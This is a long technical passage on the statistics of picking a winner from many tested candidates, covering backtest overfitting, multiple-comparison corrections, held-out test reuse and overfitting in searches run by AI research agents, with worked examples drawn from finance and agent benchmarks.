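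The assumption about time mattered even more. Hedge fund returns in one month help to predict returns in the next, and an analysis that ignored this would have accepted 34 funds instead of seven. The data were also subject to selection before any test was run, because the study included only funds with complete twelve-year records. Funds that failed during that period were missing, and no test on the remaining funds could correct for their absence.

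### Plans that can't be told apart from the best

Sometimes there is no baseline, and the evaluator wants to know whether the top-scoring plan is the best of the group. Multiple comparisons with the best is a family of methods for this problem that return a set of plans instead of a single winner. At a 95% level, the set will contain the truly best plan at least 95% of the time. A separate interval around each plan's score isn't enough, because it accounts for the error in that score but not for picking the top plan from the whole group.

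*Small Open-Weight Language Models for Crowd Decision-Making* (2026) builds a set of this kind from the differences between every pair of options. It resamples the data and records the largest error across all the pairs, measured in standard errors. The threshold c is the value that this error exceeds in only 5% of resamples. An option is excluded from the set only if another option beats it by more than c standard errors. Checking all the pairs in one step is conservative, and a stepwise version can exclude more options.

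These sets are often large. If two plans give different results on 20% of tasks, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 3.2 points on 200 tasks. With c at about 3, a plan stays in the set unless another beats it by more than 9 points. Lowering that threshold to 2 points would take about 4,500 tasks.

*The Leaderboard Lottery*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, simulated results that matched the Open LLM Leaderboard v2, a public ranking of language models, and redrew the test prompts many times. The model in first place was truly the best only 0 to 58% of the time. When the researchers applied multiple comparisons with the best to six of the leaderboard's tasks, the resulting sets included the best model at least 95% of the time but held 8 to 35 models each. If 30 models are almost equally good, the one in first place will seldom be the very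 best but may be very close to it, so a low percentage doesn't mean that the leading model is poor.

Differences in rank can be uncertain even on a large test. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such comparisons, applied Holm's procedure to nine older models' scores on MMLU, a set of 14,042 exam questions in many subjects. The correction covered all 36 pairs of models, because a ranking implicitly compares every pair even if a report mentions only a few. Three of the eight gaps between models next to each other in the ranking were not significant, including one of 1.3 points. The example used only total scores, and comparing the models question by question might have separated some of these pairs.

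Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) propose in *SOTA or Luck?* that leaderboards publish a corrected score and a range of plausible ranks for each model, and group the models into tiers. Their correction covers the whole list because luck affects scores at every rank.

The ranges also depend on what the evaluator resamples. Neuhof and Benjamini found in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* that the ranking of models on MMLU varies substantially from one subject to another, so a model that leads on the present mix of subjects may not lead on a different mix. For customer-service plans, resampling requests shows how the ranking would vary with more requests from the same customers, while resampling customers also shows how it would vary with new customers.

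If eight equally plausible winners remain after the test, the company can still choose the cheapest or the easiest to reverse, since the test gave no firm evidence against any of them.

### How strict should the hurdle be?

Financial economists have argued about this for a decade. They usually express the hurdle as a t-statistic, an estimated return divided by its standard error, and a value of about 2 corresponds to the usual 5% test. In 2016, Campbell Harvey, Yan Liu and Heqing Zhu argued that a new factor (a characteristic of companies that might predict the returns on their shares) should need a t-statistic above 3, because researchers had already tried so many. A 2020 study by Hou, Xue and Zhang, which recalculated 452 published results, seemed to support them. Zheng reports that 65% of the results had t-statistics below 1.96 and 82% were below a corrected hurdle of 2.78.

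Other researchers reached a much more favourable conclusion. In *Open Source Cross-Sectional Asset Pricing* (2022), Andrew Chen and Tom Zimmermann rebuilt the published predictors and compared each with its original paper's claims. Of the 161 that the original papers had found clearly significant, 98% again had t-statistics above 1.96. In *Is There a Replication Crisis in Finance?* (2023), Theis Jensen, Bryan Kelly and Lasse Pedersen estimated all the factors together, tested them in 93 countries, and concluded that most could be replicated.

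Part of the disagreement is about method. Hou and colleagues gave very small companies little weight, though many published effects are strongest among them. They also applied the same hurdle to every result, including some whose original evidence was weak. Chen and Zimmermann's work shows that the original calculations were seldom wrong, but it can't rule out luck, because repeating the same calculation on the same data will reproduce a lucky result. Evidence from other countries is stronger on this point, since most of the original searches used American data.

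The deeper disagreement is about how many candidates are real to begin with. Suppose researchers test 100 factors, and each real one has a true advantage of three standard errors. The table shows how many would pass on average.

| Real factors among the 100 | Hurdle | Real factors that pass | False ones that pass | False share of those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 8.4 | 2.0 | 20% |
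| 10 | 3 | 5.0 | 0.1 | 2% |
| 50 | 2 | 42 | 1.1 | 3% |
| 50 | 3 | 25 | 0.1 | 0.3% |

If only ten factors are real, raising the hurdle to 3 removes a serious problem but loses about three real discoveries. If half of them are real, the lower hurdle already works well, and the higher one rejects 17 real factors to avoid one false one. Jensen and colleagues estimate the share of real factors from the whole collection, much as the shrinkage formula uses all the candidates' scores. In their model, having many successful factors makes each one more credible, whereas in a Bonferroni correction every additional test makes the others harder to accept.

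Both sides can be partly right, because a published result may be real but exaggerated. Zheng cites McLean and Pontiff (2016), who followed 97 published predictors and found that returns were 26% lower outside the original sample and 58% lower after publication.

### The cost of rejecting good candidates

Zheng measured this drawback with simulated searches, each covering 40 strategies and 322 days of data. Five of the strategies had a real advantage and the rest were random. A plain search always adopted the strategy with the highest Sharpe ratio. A strict search adopted the best strategy that passed four checks, including a deflated Sharpe ratio of at least 0.95, and adopted nothing if none passed.

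| True advantage of the genuine strategies (standard errors) | Plain search: share of choices that were false | Strict search: how often it adopted anything | Strict search: share of adoptions that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.72 | 59% | 1.7% | 40% |
| 1.44 | 24% | 4.7% | 0% |
| 2.87 | 1% | 60% | 0% |
| 5.74 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Zheng concludes that the checks eliminate false discoveries when the advantage is weak, but at the weakest level there were fewer than ten adoptions, and 40% of them were false. When the advantage was 2.87 standard errors, the strict search adopted nothing in 40% of runs, even though the plain search would almost always have been right.

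Whether the checks are worthwhile depends on how the harm from adopting a false strategy compares with the benefit from adopting a genuine one. At 1.44 standard errors, the checks avoid a false choice in 24% of runs but give up a genuine one in 71%, so they are worthwhile only if the harm is at least about three times the benefit. At 2.87 standard errors, the harm would have to be nearly 40 times the benefit. At 0.72, the checks are worthwhile even if the harm is somewhat smaller than the benefit.

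A high rejection rate therefore doesn't show that a check works. Zheng compared the strict search with a control that adopted the plain search's choice at random, at the same overall rate as the strict search. At 1.44 standard errors, 20% of the control's adoptions were false, compared with none of the strict search's, so the checks were informative. At 2.87 standard errors, Zheng found no meaningful difference between the strict search and the control.

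### Which error rate to use

*Valuing Winners* distinguishes two situations that need different treatment. In the first, a company already has a well-tested plan and is considering a challenger. Most challengers don't improve on a good plan, and switching has a cost, so the company needs good evidence that the winning challenger is better. It therefore makes sense to control the family-wise error rate, using Hansen's test for a single winner or Romano and Wolf's procedure for several. *Valuing Winners* also warns that an overly conservative correction can lead the company to keep its old plan when the new one is better.

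In the other situation, the company has no existing plan and must pick one of the candidates. If they cost the same to adopt, requiring a statistically significant difference gains nothing, because the company can't reject them all. It should choose by score, adjusting for any differences in how much each candidate was tested.

The false discovery rate suits a shortlist that the company will test again, because a false positive then does little harm, while a good idea that is rejected is lost. But the 5% applies to the list as a whole, and plans near the bottom are more likely to be false positives than those near the top. In the earlier example, a company that chose plan E because it was the cheapest of the five would run a risk of more than 5% that the plan was a false positive.

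Romano and Wolf describe intermediate standards for very large searches, such as limiting the chance of three or more false positives rather than one or more. This limit could suit a company that adopts 20 small, independent changes at once and can tolerate two that do nothing. It would not suit changes to a payment system, where a single bad change could do serious damage.

Under any of these standards, a plan may miss the hurdle because it has had too little testing. Zheng's framework classes such a plan as pending and rejects only plans with evidence against them. If a plan has a margin of 7 points and a standard error of 5, the company can keep its current plan for now and run the new one on more tasks.

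## The probability that the winner was overfitted

The same table of results can also show how reliable it is to pick the highest scorer. An evaluator can find the winner on half of the tasks, see where it ranks on the other half, and repeat this with different splits. If the winner often falls in the lower half of the ranking on the other tasks, its lead came mostly from peculiarities of the tasks used to choose it.

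In *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014) turned this idea into a measure for trading strategies. The probability of backtest overfitting (PBO) is the probability that the candidate with the best score on the selection data falls below the median of all candidates on other data. Overfitting here refers to the choice among finished candidates, not to the tuning of any one of them.

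A PBO of 0.60 therefore describes the procedure of taking the top scorer from this particular set, not the chance that the winning plan is bad. Whether the winner stays first or drops to last place, its rank doesn't show how good it is, because the plans could all be excellent or all be useless.

PBO also differs from a p-value in that it measures how often the selection failed on the available data, without first assuming that the plan has no advantage. A plan picked at random would fall below the median about half the time, so a PBO near 0.5 suggests that the scores didn't help with the choice.

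### Every half against the other half

Bailey and colleagues estimate PBO by a method called combinatorially symmetric cross-validation:

1. Take the table of results, leaving out the baseline's column.
2. Cut the rows into an even number of equal blocks.
3. Take half of the blocks as the selection half. The other blocks form the test half.
4. Find the candidate with the highest score on the selection half, and rank it against all the others on the test half.
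5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every possible choice of half the blocks. PBO is the share of these splits in which the winner ranks below the median on the test half.

Four blocks give six splits, and 16 blocks give 12,870. Bailey and colleagues consider 16 reasonable in most cases. The score can be any measure that makes sense on part of the table, such as a success rate or a Sharpe ratio.

Suppose an agent has tested four plans on 200 tasks, in four blocks of 50. The table shows how many tasks each plan passed.

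| Plan | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 42 | 36 | 30 | 30 | 138 |
| B | 34 | 34 | 35 | 34 | 137 |
| C | 30 | 37 | 31 | 36 | 134 |
| D | 31 | 30 | 33 | 32 | 126 |

Each half contains 100 tasks, so the passes in the next table are also percentages.

| Selection blocks | Winner | Passes | Test blocks | Winner's passes | Winner's place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
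| 1 and 2 | A | 78 | 3 and 4 | 60 | 4th |
| 1 and 3 | A | 72 | 2 and 4 | 66 | 3rd |
| 1 and 4 | A | 72 | 2 and 3 | 66 | 3rd |
| 2 and 3 | B | 69 | 1 and 4 | 68 | 2nd |
| 2 and 4 | C | 73 | 1 and 3 | 61 | 4th |
| 3 and 4 | B | 69 | 1 and 2 | 68 | 2nd |

The winner finishes third or fourth, below the median, in four of the six splits, so PBO is 0.67. Plan A has the highest total because of its 42 passes in block 1. It wins whenever that block is in the selection half, then drops to third or fourth in the test half. On average, the winners passed 72% of tasks in the selection halves and 65% in the test halves, while a plan picked at random would have passed 67%.

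Bailey and colleagues also convert the winner's place in each split into a number that shows how far it fell. They count the place from the bottom, divide it by the number of candidates plus one to get a relative rank ω, and calculate λ = ln(ω / (1 − ω)). With four plans, λ is 0.41 for second place, −0.41 for third and −1.39 for fourth. PBO is the share of splits in which λ is negative.

### Tests on simulated prices

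In one test, Bailey and colleagues generated 1,000 days of random prices and searched 8,800 rules for trading on fixed days of the month. The best rule had an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.27, although no rule could have worked, and PBO was 0.55. They then generated new prices with a real upward shift at the start of each month. The best rule now had a Sharpe ratio of 1.54, and PBO was only 0.13. An investor who saw only the Sharpe ratios would have had little reason to suspect that the first was pure luck.

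They also mixed one good strategy with 99 worthless ones. When the good strategy had an annual Sharpe ratio of 1 over 1,000 days, PBO was between 0.7 and 0.8, because a lucky worthless strategy often performed best in the half of the data used for selection. Doubling the number of days reduced PBO to between 0.4 and 0.5.

However, these mixtures exaggerate overfitting because the researchers rescaled every series to have exactly the intended Sharpe ratio over the whole period. A worthless strategy that did well in one half therefore had to do badly in the other, and PBO was close to 1 when all 100 strategies were worthless. With ordinary random returns, luck in one half is unrelated to luck in the other, and PBO averages about 0.5. The researchers used the same rescaling when they checked the method's accuracy and found an average error of 2.1 percentage points.

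There is no agreed limit for an acceptable PBO. Bailey and colleagues suggest rejecting anything above 0.05, by analogy with significance tests. The commercial system in *Equity Strategy Backtesting* accepts values up to 0.50. Since that is about the average for a search in which no strategy really works, many such searches will pass.

### Forming blocks from agent tasks

Related tasks have to stay in the same block here too. In the earlier example of 200 requests from 40 customers, if a customer's requests were spread over several blocks, a plan that happens to suit that customer could do well in both halves, and PBO would understate the risk of overfitting for new customers. If each customer made five requests, putting five whole customers in each block gives eight blocks of 25 requests, and 70 splits. For a coding agent, the natural group is a software project, because problems in one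 project often require the same knowledge. Repeated runs on the same task should also stay in the same block.

The evaluator can assign the groups to blocks at random and repeat the calculation with several assignments, in case one is unusual. If requests change over the year, blocks of consecutive weeks are more informative because they show whether the winner keeps its rank across periods.

An agent that learns from its scores poses a harder problem. By the time it writes its fiftieth plan, it may have seen results from every block, so neither half of a split is unseen data for that plan. A plan fitted to all the blocks can do well in both halves of every split, which makes PBO too low. Bailey and colleagues recommend that each guided search contribute only its final result to the table. An evaluator who did this would get only one column from a search of 100 plans, so they would have to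 run many searches to fill the table.

### Results from an agent's searches

Gençay instead used a column for every strategy in the trial ledger. In his August 2026 experiments, he calculated PBO from 16 blocks of the search years, then compared the strategies' performance in later years that the search had not used.

| Search | Trials | PBO | Best strategy's Sharpe ratio, search years | Later years |
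|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, exchange-traded funds | 20 | 0.80 | 0.37 | −0.23 |
| Standard price rules, American shares | 9 | 0.83 | −0.04 | −0.20 |
| GPT-4.1, American shares | 102 | 0.01 | 1.69 | 0.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, American shares | about 80 | 0.51 | 0.44 | −0.33 |
| GPT-4.1, variations on one proposal | 21 | 0.11 | −0.80 | −0.75 |

Gençay presents the first result as a successful prediction, because the PBO of 0.80 came from the search years alone and the agent's strategy then lost 21% over the next nine years. By his description, though, the ledger also included the strategies he used for comparison. Two of them, the S&P 500 fund and a simple trend-following rule, had Sharpe ratios of 0.42 in the search years, higher than the agent's, and stayed profitable in the later years. If they were in the table, the 0.80 applies to picking the best of all 20 strategies and is less specific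 to the agent's choice than it appears.

In the search of nine price rules, the winner typically dropped to eighth place on the test half. PBO is coarse with only nine candidates. Gençay's version counts the exact middle place as a failure, so a winner placed at random would have a PBO of 0.56. He warns of similar coarseness in searches with around 20 candidates.

The GPT-4.1 search with 102 trials had almost the lowest possible PBO, yet its winner did poorly afterwards. In 99% of the splits, the winner on one half of the 2017–2021 data also ranked above the median on the other half. But most of the candidates lost money, so a strategy could stay above the median with a small profit or even a loss. Gençay concludes that the winner kept its rank among these weak candidates but lost its profit. The later results fit this explanation, since the winner's Sharpe ratio of 0.18 was still higher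 than the 0.01 of a simple momentum rule and the −0.09 of a random portfolio.

PBO also couldn't detect a change after 2021, because both halves of every split came from the search years. If a pattern holds throughout those years and then disappears, the strategy that exploits it will rank well in every split. A low PBO can also accompany losses without such a change. The last search in the table had a PBO of only 0.11, although its strategy lost money in both periods.

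Programs with low PBO also lost heavily in an earlier experiment. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cryptocurrency Trading*, Gort, Liu and colleagues (2022) trained trading programs by trial and error with three algorithms and accepted those with a PBO below 0.10. In a two-month test during which the market crashed twice, the two accepted programs lost 35% and 59%, and the rejected one lost 59%. Holding equal amounts of the ten currencies lost 48%. The researchers conclude that less overfitted programs did better, but the evidence comes from a single short period, and one accepted program did worse than holding the currencies.

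Bailey and colleagues anticipated part of this problem and recommended a second figure, the share of splits in which the winner loses money on the test half. For customer-service plans, the equivalent is how often the winner does worse than the plan already in use. If the existing plan in the four-plan example passes 32 tasks in every block, it beats the winner in two of the six splits. This figure would help identify a winner that only outranks bad candidates, but it depends on the same data and can't detect a later change in the market.

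### Objections and replies

Very bad candidates can make PBO misleadingly low. Suppose 90 of an agent's 100 plans each succeed on 30% of tasks, and the other ten each succeed on 60%. The winner will almost always be one of those ten and rank above the median, so PBO will be close to zero even though the choice among the ten is luck.

Da Costa and Gebbie (2020), in *Learning low-frequency temporal patterns for quantitative trading*, met this problem when they tested neural networks on South African shares. PBO was 0.063 for their narrower second search of 1,512 configurations, which they had designed after seeing earlier results. Adding the broad first search made the selection look safer by lowering PBO to 0.017. The combined set had 21,653 configurations, some of which had failed to learn and made no profit.

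Bailey and colleagues reply that researchers should not test obviously flawed candidates, but must report every candidate they do test. An agent will still produce some broken plans. The evaluator can exclude them by a rule that doesn't depend on the scores, such as removing plans that crash, and report PBO with and without them. Removing the lowest scorers would bias PBO upward, because the remaining plans would have similar totals, so a plan that was ahead on one half would tend to be behind on the other. Bailey and colleagues also warn against using PBO to guide a search, since an agent rewarded for a low PBO could get one by adding bad plans.

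The number of splits can give a false impression of precision. Koshiyama and Firoozye (2019), in *Avoiding Backtesting Overfitting by Covariance-Penalties*, object that the splits reuse the same blocks, which undermines standard errors and significance tests. With 16 blocks, two selection halves share four of their eight blocks on average. Bailey and colleagues calculated a standard error below 0.0045, but they treated the 12,870 splits as independent. If two plans are equally good, PBO is about equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, however many splits the evaluator averages. PBO still describes the data used to calculate it, but it can be a poor guide to what would happen with new data.

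Koshiyama and Firoozye add that the method doesn't fully preserve chronological order. In some splits, the selection half comes from later years than the test half. This matters less for customer requests that arrive in no meaningful order.

If 100 plans all succeed on between 69% and 70% of tasks, the winner's rank on the test half is almost random, yet the company loses at most one percentage point by choosing the wrong plan. Bailey and colleagues accept that PBO can be high when all the candidates are good. The evaluator should therefore report how far the winner's score drops as well as its rank. Copies can also distort the ranks, because 20 wordings of one idea can take up the ranks around the winner or determine the median. Combining each group of copies into one candidate before the calculation avoids this.

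Finally, each split's winner is based on half of the data, whereas the evaluator chose a plan using all of it. A choice based on half of the results is wrong more often, as in the earlier example of two plans with true success rates of 60% and 70%. PBO therefore tends to overstate the risk for a plan chosen on all the data. Bailey and colleagues recommend having twice as many observations as the selection itself needs, which is easier to get with agent tasks than with market history.

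### Selection checks tested on planted strategies

Zheng's October 2026 study planted genuine strategies among random ones to test four selection checks. Besides a deflated Sharpe ratio of at least 0.95, the checks required:

- a positive average return in at least three of four sub-periods
- a positive average return after removing the five best days
- enough observations for the size of the measured advantage

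Like PBO, the check on sub-periods compares different parts of the data, but it depends on the strategy's own return, not its rank. A strategy that merely loses less than the others would fail this check.

Zheng's simulations based on Chinese funds used families of similar strategies, whereas the candidates in the searches described earlier were independent. When the genuine strategies had an advantage of about 1.5 standard errors, 19% of the plain search's choices were false. With the checks, only 7% of runs led to an adoption, and one of those 29 adoptions was false. According to Zheng, the checks mainly cause missed opportunities when the advantage exceeds about 2.5 standard errors.

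The check on the number of observations made no difference in the independent-candidate searches, because the deflated Sharpe ratio already rejected every strategy it would have removed. In another test, Zheng used the 29 funds as the candidates and gave some of them an extra return. The plain search always picked one of those funds, so the checks could only do harm by rejecting it. Whether a check helps therefore depends on the kind of candidates as well as the strength of their advantage.

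Zheng did not test PBO, but *Equity Strategy Backtesting* included it as one of five checks in simulated searches of 20 to 5,000 candidates. In searches with one genuine strategy, the typical winner's later Sharpe ratio fell from 1.4 to 0.5 as the number of candidates grew, because lucky strategies won more often. PBO hardly changed, so a low PBO can't replace a correction for the number of trials. Longer records did improve PBO in searches with a genuine strategy, and left it about the same in searches without one.

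In the company's records, PBO was exactly zero in 14.4% of 359,062 backtests because the calculation had broken down. Software that automates the calculation should check for this before treating a zero as a pass.

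## Held-out tests and what reuse does to them

The corrections described so far all use scores from the search itself. If an evaluator has tasks that the search didn't use, they can instead run the winning plan on those tasks after the search ends.

### One test on fresh tasks

The winner's error on fresh tasks is unrelated to why it was chosen, so the error averages out to zero no matter how many plans the search tried. In the running example, the winner's average score would fall from 81% to about 67% on fresh tasks. The evaluator doesn't need to know the number of trials, their correlations or the spread of their scores.

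The fresh score is correct only on average, and a small test is imprecise. With 50 fresh tasks, the score of a 67% plan has a standard error of 6.6 points. Such a test has only about a one in four chance of showing that the plan beats 60%, the average of the candidates. For an 80% chance, at a one-sided 5% level, the evaluator needs about 300 tasks:

n ≈ [(1.645 × √(0.60 × 0.40) + 0.842 × √(0.67 × 0.33)) / 0.07]² ≈ 295

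A score is more than 1.645 standard errors too high by chance 5% of the time, and the 0.842 adds the margin needed for an 80% chance of success. The search in the example took 5,000 test runs, so the final test increases the number of runs by about 6%.

This calculation assumes the 60% is known. If it is the unknown success rate of an existing plan, the evaluator has to measure both plans, which takes about 580 tasks per plan on separate samples. If the evaluator instead runs both plans on the same tasks, and their results differ on 20% of them, about 250 tasks are enough.

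Trading strategies need far longer tests. By Gençay's calculation, mentioned earlier, a strategy with a true annual Sharpe ratio of 0.6 needs about eleven years for that ratio to be 1.96 standard errors above zero. Half of such strategies would still miss that mark, because the measured ratio is as likely to fall below 0.6 as above it. An 80% chance of passing a one-sided 5% test, the standard applied to the plan above, takes about 17 years.

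### Related tasks and tasks in time order

New tasks from the same customer may not be independent of the old ones, so the evaluator should hold out whole customers, as when forming blocks. Related tasks within the final test also make it less precise. If 300 requests come from 60 customers, and results for the same customer have a correlation of 0.2, the test is only as precise as one with 167 unrelated requests.

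When tasks have a time order, a random split lets the search use data from after the tasks it is tested on. Walk-forward testing prevents this by always testing on later data. For example, an analyst tunes a strategy on 2015–2019 and tests it on 2020, then tunes it again on 2016–2020 and tests it on 2021, and so on. Together, the yearly test results form a record in which every trade depends only on earlier data. This record measures how well retuning the strategy each year works, not how well any single version does. A customer service team could similarly choose a plan using eight weeks of requests, test it on the next two weeks, and then move the window forward. This would reveal a plan that fails during the holiday season.

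A walk-forward test doesn't remove selection, because an analyst who puts fifty strategies through the same test and reports the best has still run fifty trials. The test also doesn't help if the model that wrote the strategy was trained on data that covers what happened in the test years.

Some data also need a gap between the two periods. When a company judges a plan by whether the customer complains again within 30 days, the result for a request on 20 December depends on events up to 19 January. If the test period starts on 1 January, a courier strike that week could affect both the choice of plan and its test. Leaving out the last 30 days of requests before the test period removes the overlap. Trading has the same problem when a strategy predicts returns over several weeks. A longer gap also weakens the link between neighbouring periods that arises when, for example, a run of turbulent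 days spans the boundary, but it leaves less data.

Cross-fitting, described earlier with two halves, suits an evaluator who has too few tasks to set any aside. With 200 tasks in five groups of 40, the evaluator chooses a plan using four groups, scores it on the fifth, repeats this for each group and averages the five scores. Each choice uses 160 tasks, but all 200 contribute to the estimate, making it about as precise as a test on 200 fresh tasks. The evaluator may choose different plans in different rounds, so the average measures the procedure of choosing on 160 tasks rather than one particular plan.

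Cross-fitting protects against luck in choosing a plan, but not against conditions that change over time, because some rounds choose on later tasks and test on earlier ones. It also assumes that the agent wrote its plans without seeing results on any of the 200 tasks. If the agent learned from those results, the evaluator has to repeat the whole search for each group.

### How held-out data becomes selection data

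A fresh test does not inflate the score when it is used once, on one plan. Suppose an evaluator tests two equally good plans on the 300 tasks and reports the better result. If both plans truly succeed on 60% of tasks and their errors are independent, that result is 1.6 percentage points too high on average. With ten such plans, the best result is 4.4 points too high on average.

Held-out scores can become much less accurate when earlier scores influence later plans. If someone writes k plans without seeing any held-out scores, the largest error in the plans' scores grows roughly as √(log k / n), where n is the number of held-out tasks. Mania and colleagues note that if each plan can depend on earlier held-out scores, the error can grow as √(k/n).

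Suppose, as an extreme case, that a test has 200 yes/no questions and an agent that knows none of the answers submits 100 random answer sheets. The best sheet scores about 59% by luck. The agent then takes every sheet that scored at least 50% and submits a new one that answers each question the way most of those sheets did. The new sheet scores about 65% on average, although the agent would still get only about half of any other questions right. The sheets it kept were, on average, right slightly more than half the time, and the majority vote combines those small advantages. An agent can produce a similar effect unintentionally by combining features of its highest-scoring plans, to the extent that those scores were luck.

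Reusing held-out tests in ordinary research has usually done far less damage. Mania and colleagues cite work by Recht and others, who built new test sets for the image benchmarks ImageNet and CIFAR-10 after the original sets had been heavily reused for years. Models scored lower on the new sets, but those that had done better on the old sets generally did better on the new ones too.

Data can also be held out from one part of a system while another part uses it for selection. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system that rewrites the code of a research agent. Each version of the agent works on a set of tasks guided by public scores, and the system then grades it on private data that the agent never sees. In an eight-day run, the system kept seven of 99 rewrites and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Because the system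 used the private data to choose between versions, 0.778 is a selection score.

Srikanth and colleagues therefore ran the original agent and two of the improved versions on four benchmarks that had not influenced the search. Both improved versions beat the original on all four, which means much of the improvement was real. The final version had the highest grade, but it beat the other improved version on only two of the four.

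A stricter design uses separate tasks for search, validation and testing. In *Kernel Autoresearch for Open-Ended Model Discovery*, Suwandi, Yin and Murphy (2026) had coding agents write kernels, formulas a statistical model uses to measure how similar two data points are. The agents received feedback only from the search tasks. After a search ended, the researchers froze every kernel it had produced, chose one using 50 validation tasks and tested it on 60 others. These test tasks came from six families of functions absent from the search and validation sets.

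No agent had seen the validation tasks, so the selection error depends on the number of frozen kernels rather than on the enormous number of programs the agents could have written. In seven searches using a mix of three language models, six of the chosen kernels beat the strongest standard kernel on the test tasks, and the average error was 3% lower.

### Rationing access to held-out data

Sealing the test tasks until the end is simple, but an agent may need to check for overfitting during the search. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, designed a method called Thresholdout that allows repeated checks by revealing very little each time. For an agent's plans, it works like this:

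1. Choose a tolerance, such as 1 percentage point, and a budget for the number of times the held-out data may reveal an overfitted plan.
2. When the agent submits a plan, calculate its score on the search tasks and on the held-out tasks.
3. If the two scores differ by less than the tolerance, return the search score. The agent learns only that the scores are close.
4. Otherwise, return the held-out score with a little random noise added, and reduce the budget by one.
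5. Stop answering when the budget runs out.

The comparison in step 3 also includes random noise, an idea taken from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics without exposing any individual's data. The noise keeps any single held-out task from having much influence on the answers, so the agent can't learn the peculiarities of those tasks. Dwork and colleagues proved that, with high probability, every answer stays close to the plan's true value until the budget runs out, however the agent uses earlier answers. The number of held-out tasks required grows only with the logarithm of the number of plans, but much faster with the number of overfitted plans the budget allows.

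The guarantee is nevertheless of little use for a search of ordinary size. Suppose an evaluator wants all 100 answers to be within 10 points of the truth, with 95% confidence, and allows for ten overfitted plans. With the theorem's constants, this takes about 14 million held-out tasks. Testing each plan on its own 415 fresh tasks would give the same assurance with about 41,500 in total. Thresholdout needs fewer tasks than separate testing only above roughly 30,000 plans. Dwork and colleagues chose simple constants over tight ones, so the method may work with much less data, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

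Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, tackled a narrower problem. Competition sites such as Kaggle rank participants' models on hidden data, and participants use the published scores to improve their next submission. The Ladder keeps the best score accurate without giving an accurate score for every submission:

1. Store the participant's best score so far.
2. Score each new submission on the hidden data.
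3. If it beats the best score by more than a fixed step, publish the new score, rounded to the nearest step, and store it as the best.
4. Otherwise, publish the old best score again.

If the published best score moves in steps of 2 points, it can rise at most about 50 times, so most submissions just get the previous score back and the participant learns little about the hidden data. Blum and Hardt proved that after k submissions scored on n examples, the published best score is within about (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) of the true one, up to a constant factor, whatever strategy the participant uses. They also showed that no method can do better than about √(log k / n).

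The step is hard to choose in advance, so Blum and Hardt's second version instead requires a new submission to lead by one standard error of the difference between the two sets of results. For the earlier pair of plans that differ on 20% of 200 tasks, that is about 3.2 percentage points. The rule is a filter rather than a proper significance test, because it doesn't adjust for repeated testing. A stricter filter also rejects more real improvements, as happened in the prompt-rewriting loops described earlier.

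Blum and Hardt attacked both systems with random answer sheets, as in the example above, using 4,000 hidden yes/no labels. Kaggle's usual scoring soon gave results far above the 50% that the final submission scored on other data. The Ladder's score stayed within the range expected from the best of that many random sheets. Blum and Hardt also used the Ladder to rescore 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition on photo quality, and the rankings hardly changed. That competition had seen little overfitting, so this result shows that the Ladder did no harm there but doesn't show that it prevented overfitting.

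The guarantee weakens if one participant opens several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the amount of data the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Eight parallel agent workers that share their findings would have the same problem if each had its own Ladder, so they should share one.

### Validation gaps in AI research agents

Research agents often choose their final submission by a validation score, calculated on data kept apart from training. Hambardzumyan and colleagues cite an experiment by Toledo and colleagues (2025) with agents that enter past Kaggle competitions. Choosing each final submission by its test score instead would have raised the share of runs that won a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points. Real agents can't see test scores, and the figure overstates what a better selection rule could gain, because the same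 scores were used to choose each submission and to decide whether it won a medal.

The 2026 agent AIRA2 reduced this gap with the fixed data splits and separate scoring program described earlier. Its developers used 80% of the labelled data for training, 10% for scoring during the search and 10% for the final choice. On 30 Kaggle competitions, the agent ranked ahead of 71.8% of entrants on average after 24 hours and 76.0% after 72 hours. When agents split the data and scored themselves instead, the figures were 56.8% and 56.3%. The paper's text gives slightly smaller gains than these numbers imply.

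Choosing the final submission on the search data worked almost as well as choosing it on the untouched 10%, so most of the improvement came from consistent, external scoring. In some runs without this protocol, a bug in an agent's own scoring code produced a perfect score, which ruined the rest of the search. With the protocol, choosing by the test score would have gained only about four more percentile points. Hambardzumyan and colleagues add that real overfitting may still appear when agents have more computing power.

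*VHarness-SRSI* (Lin, Dong and colleagues, 2026) examined individual decisions in a search for a better harness, the program that decides which frames a video model sees and which tools it uses. Claude Opus 5 rewrote the harness, and a new version replaced the current best if the video model answered more validation questions correctly with it. In the first 87 candidates of each run on one benchmark, between 94% and 100% of these replacements had gains within 1.96 standard errors of zero, depending on how much of the harness Claude could change.

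Promotions were typically based on gains of 0.5 to 0.9 points on 450 questions. In the simplest searches, a rewrite changed whether an answer was correct on about 25 questions on average, which gives the difference in scores a standard error of 1.1 points. Detecting a real 1-point gain 80% of the time, at a one-sided 5% level, would take about 3,500 questions.

A search can make real progress even when many of its promotions are uncertain. In one run, validation accuracy rose by 8.5 points and accuracy on 2,250 held-out questions rose by 5.0 points. But the search also lost good ideas. Lin and colleagues estimate that the current best harness's score was about 1 point too high because it had won partly by luck. Every challenger had to beat that inflated score. Of the rejected candidates later tested on held-out questions, 37% did better than the harness that had beaten them. Rescoring the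 current best on new questions before each comparison would remove this handicap.

On another benchmark, the researchers also varied what Claude saw about the validation questions. The table shows how far validation accuracy exceeded held-out accuracy, and how much of a 1-point validation lead remained on held-out questions.

| What Claude saw | Average gap (points) | Lead that remained (points) |
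|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong results and usage counts | 2.0 | 0.54 |
| Also question text and full logs | 2.9 | 0.35 |
| Also video frames | 3.2 | 0.30 |

Handwritten harnesses had no such gap. Random noise accounted for roughly 15% of the differences in each of the three conditions. The rest of the lost lead came from harnesses overfitting to the validation questions. AIRA2's developers found little overfitting of this kind, but their agents never saw the answers to the questions used for scoring.

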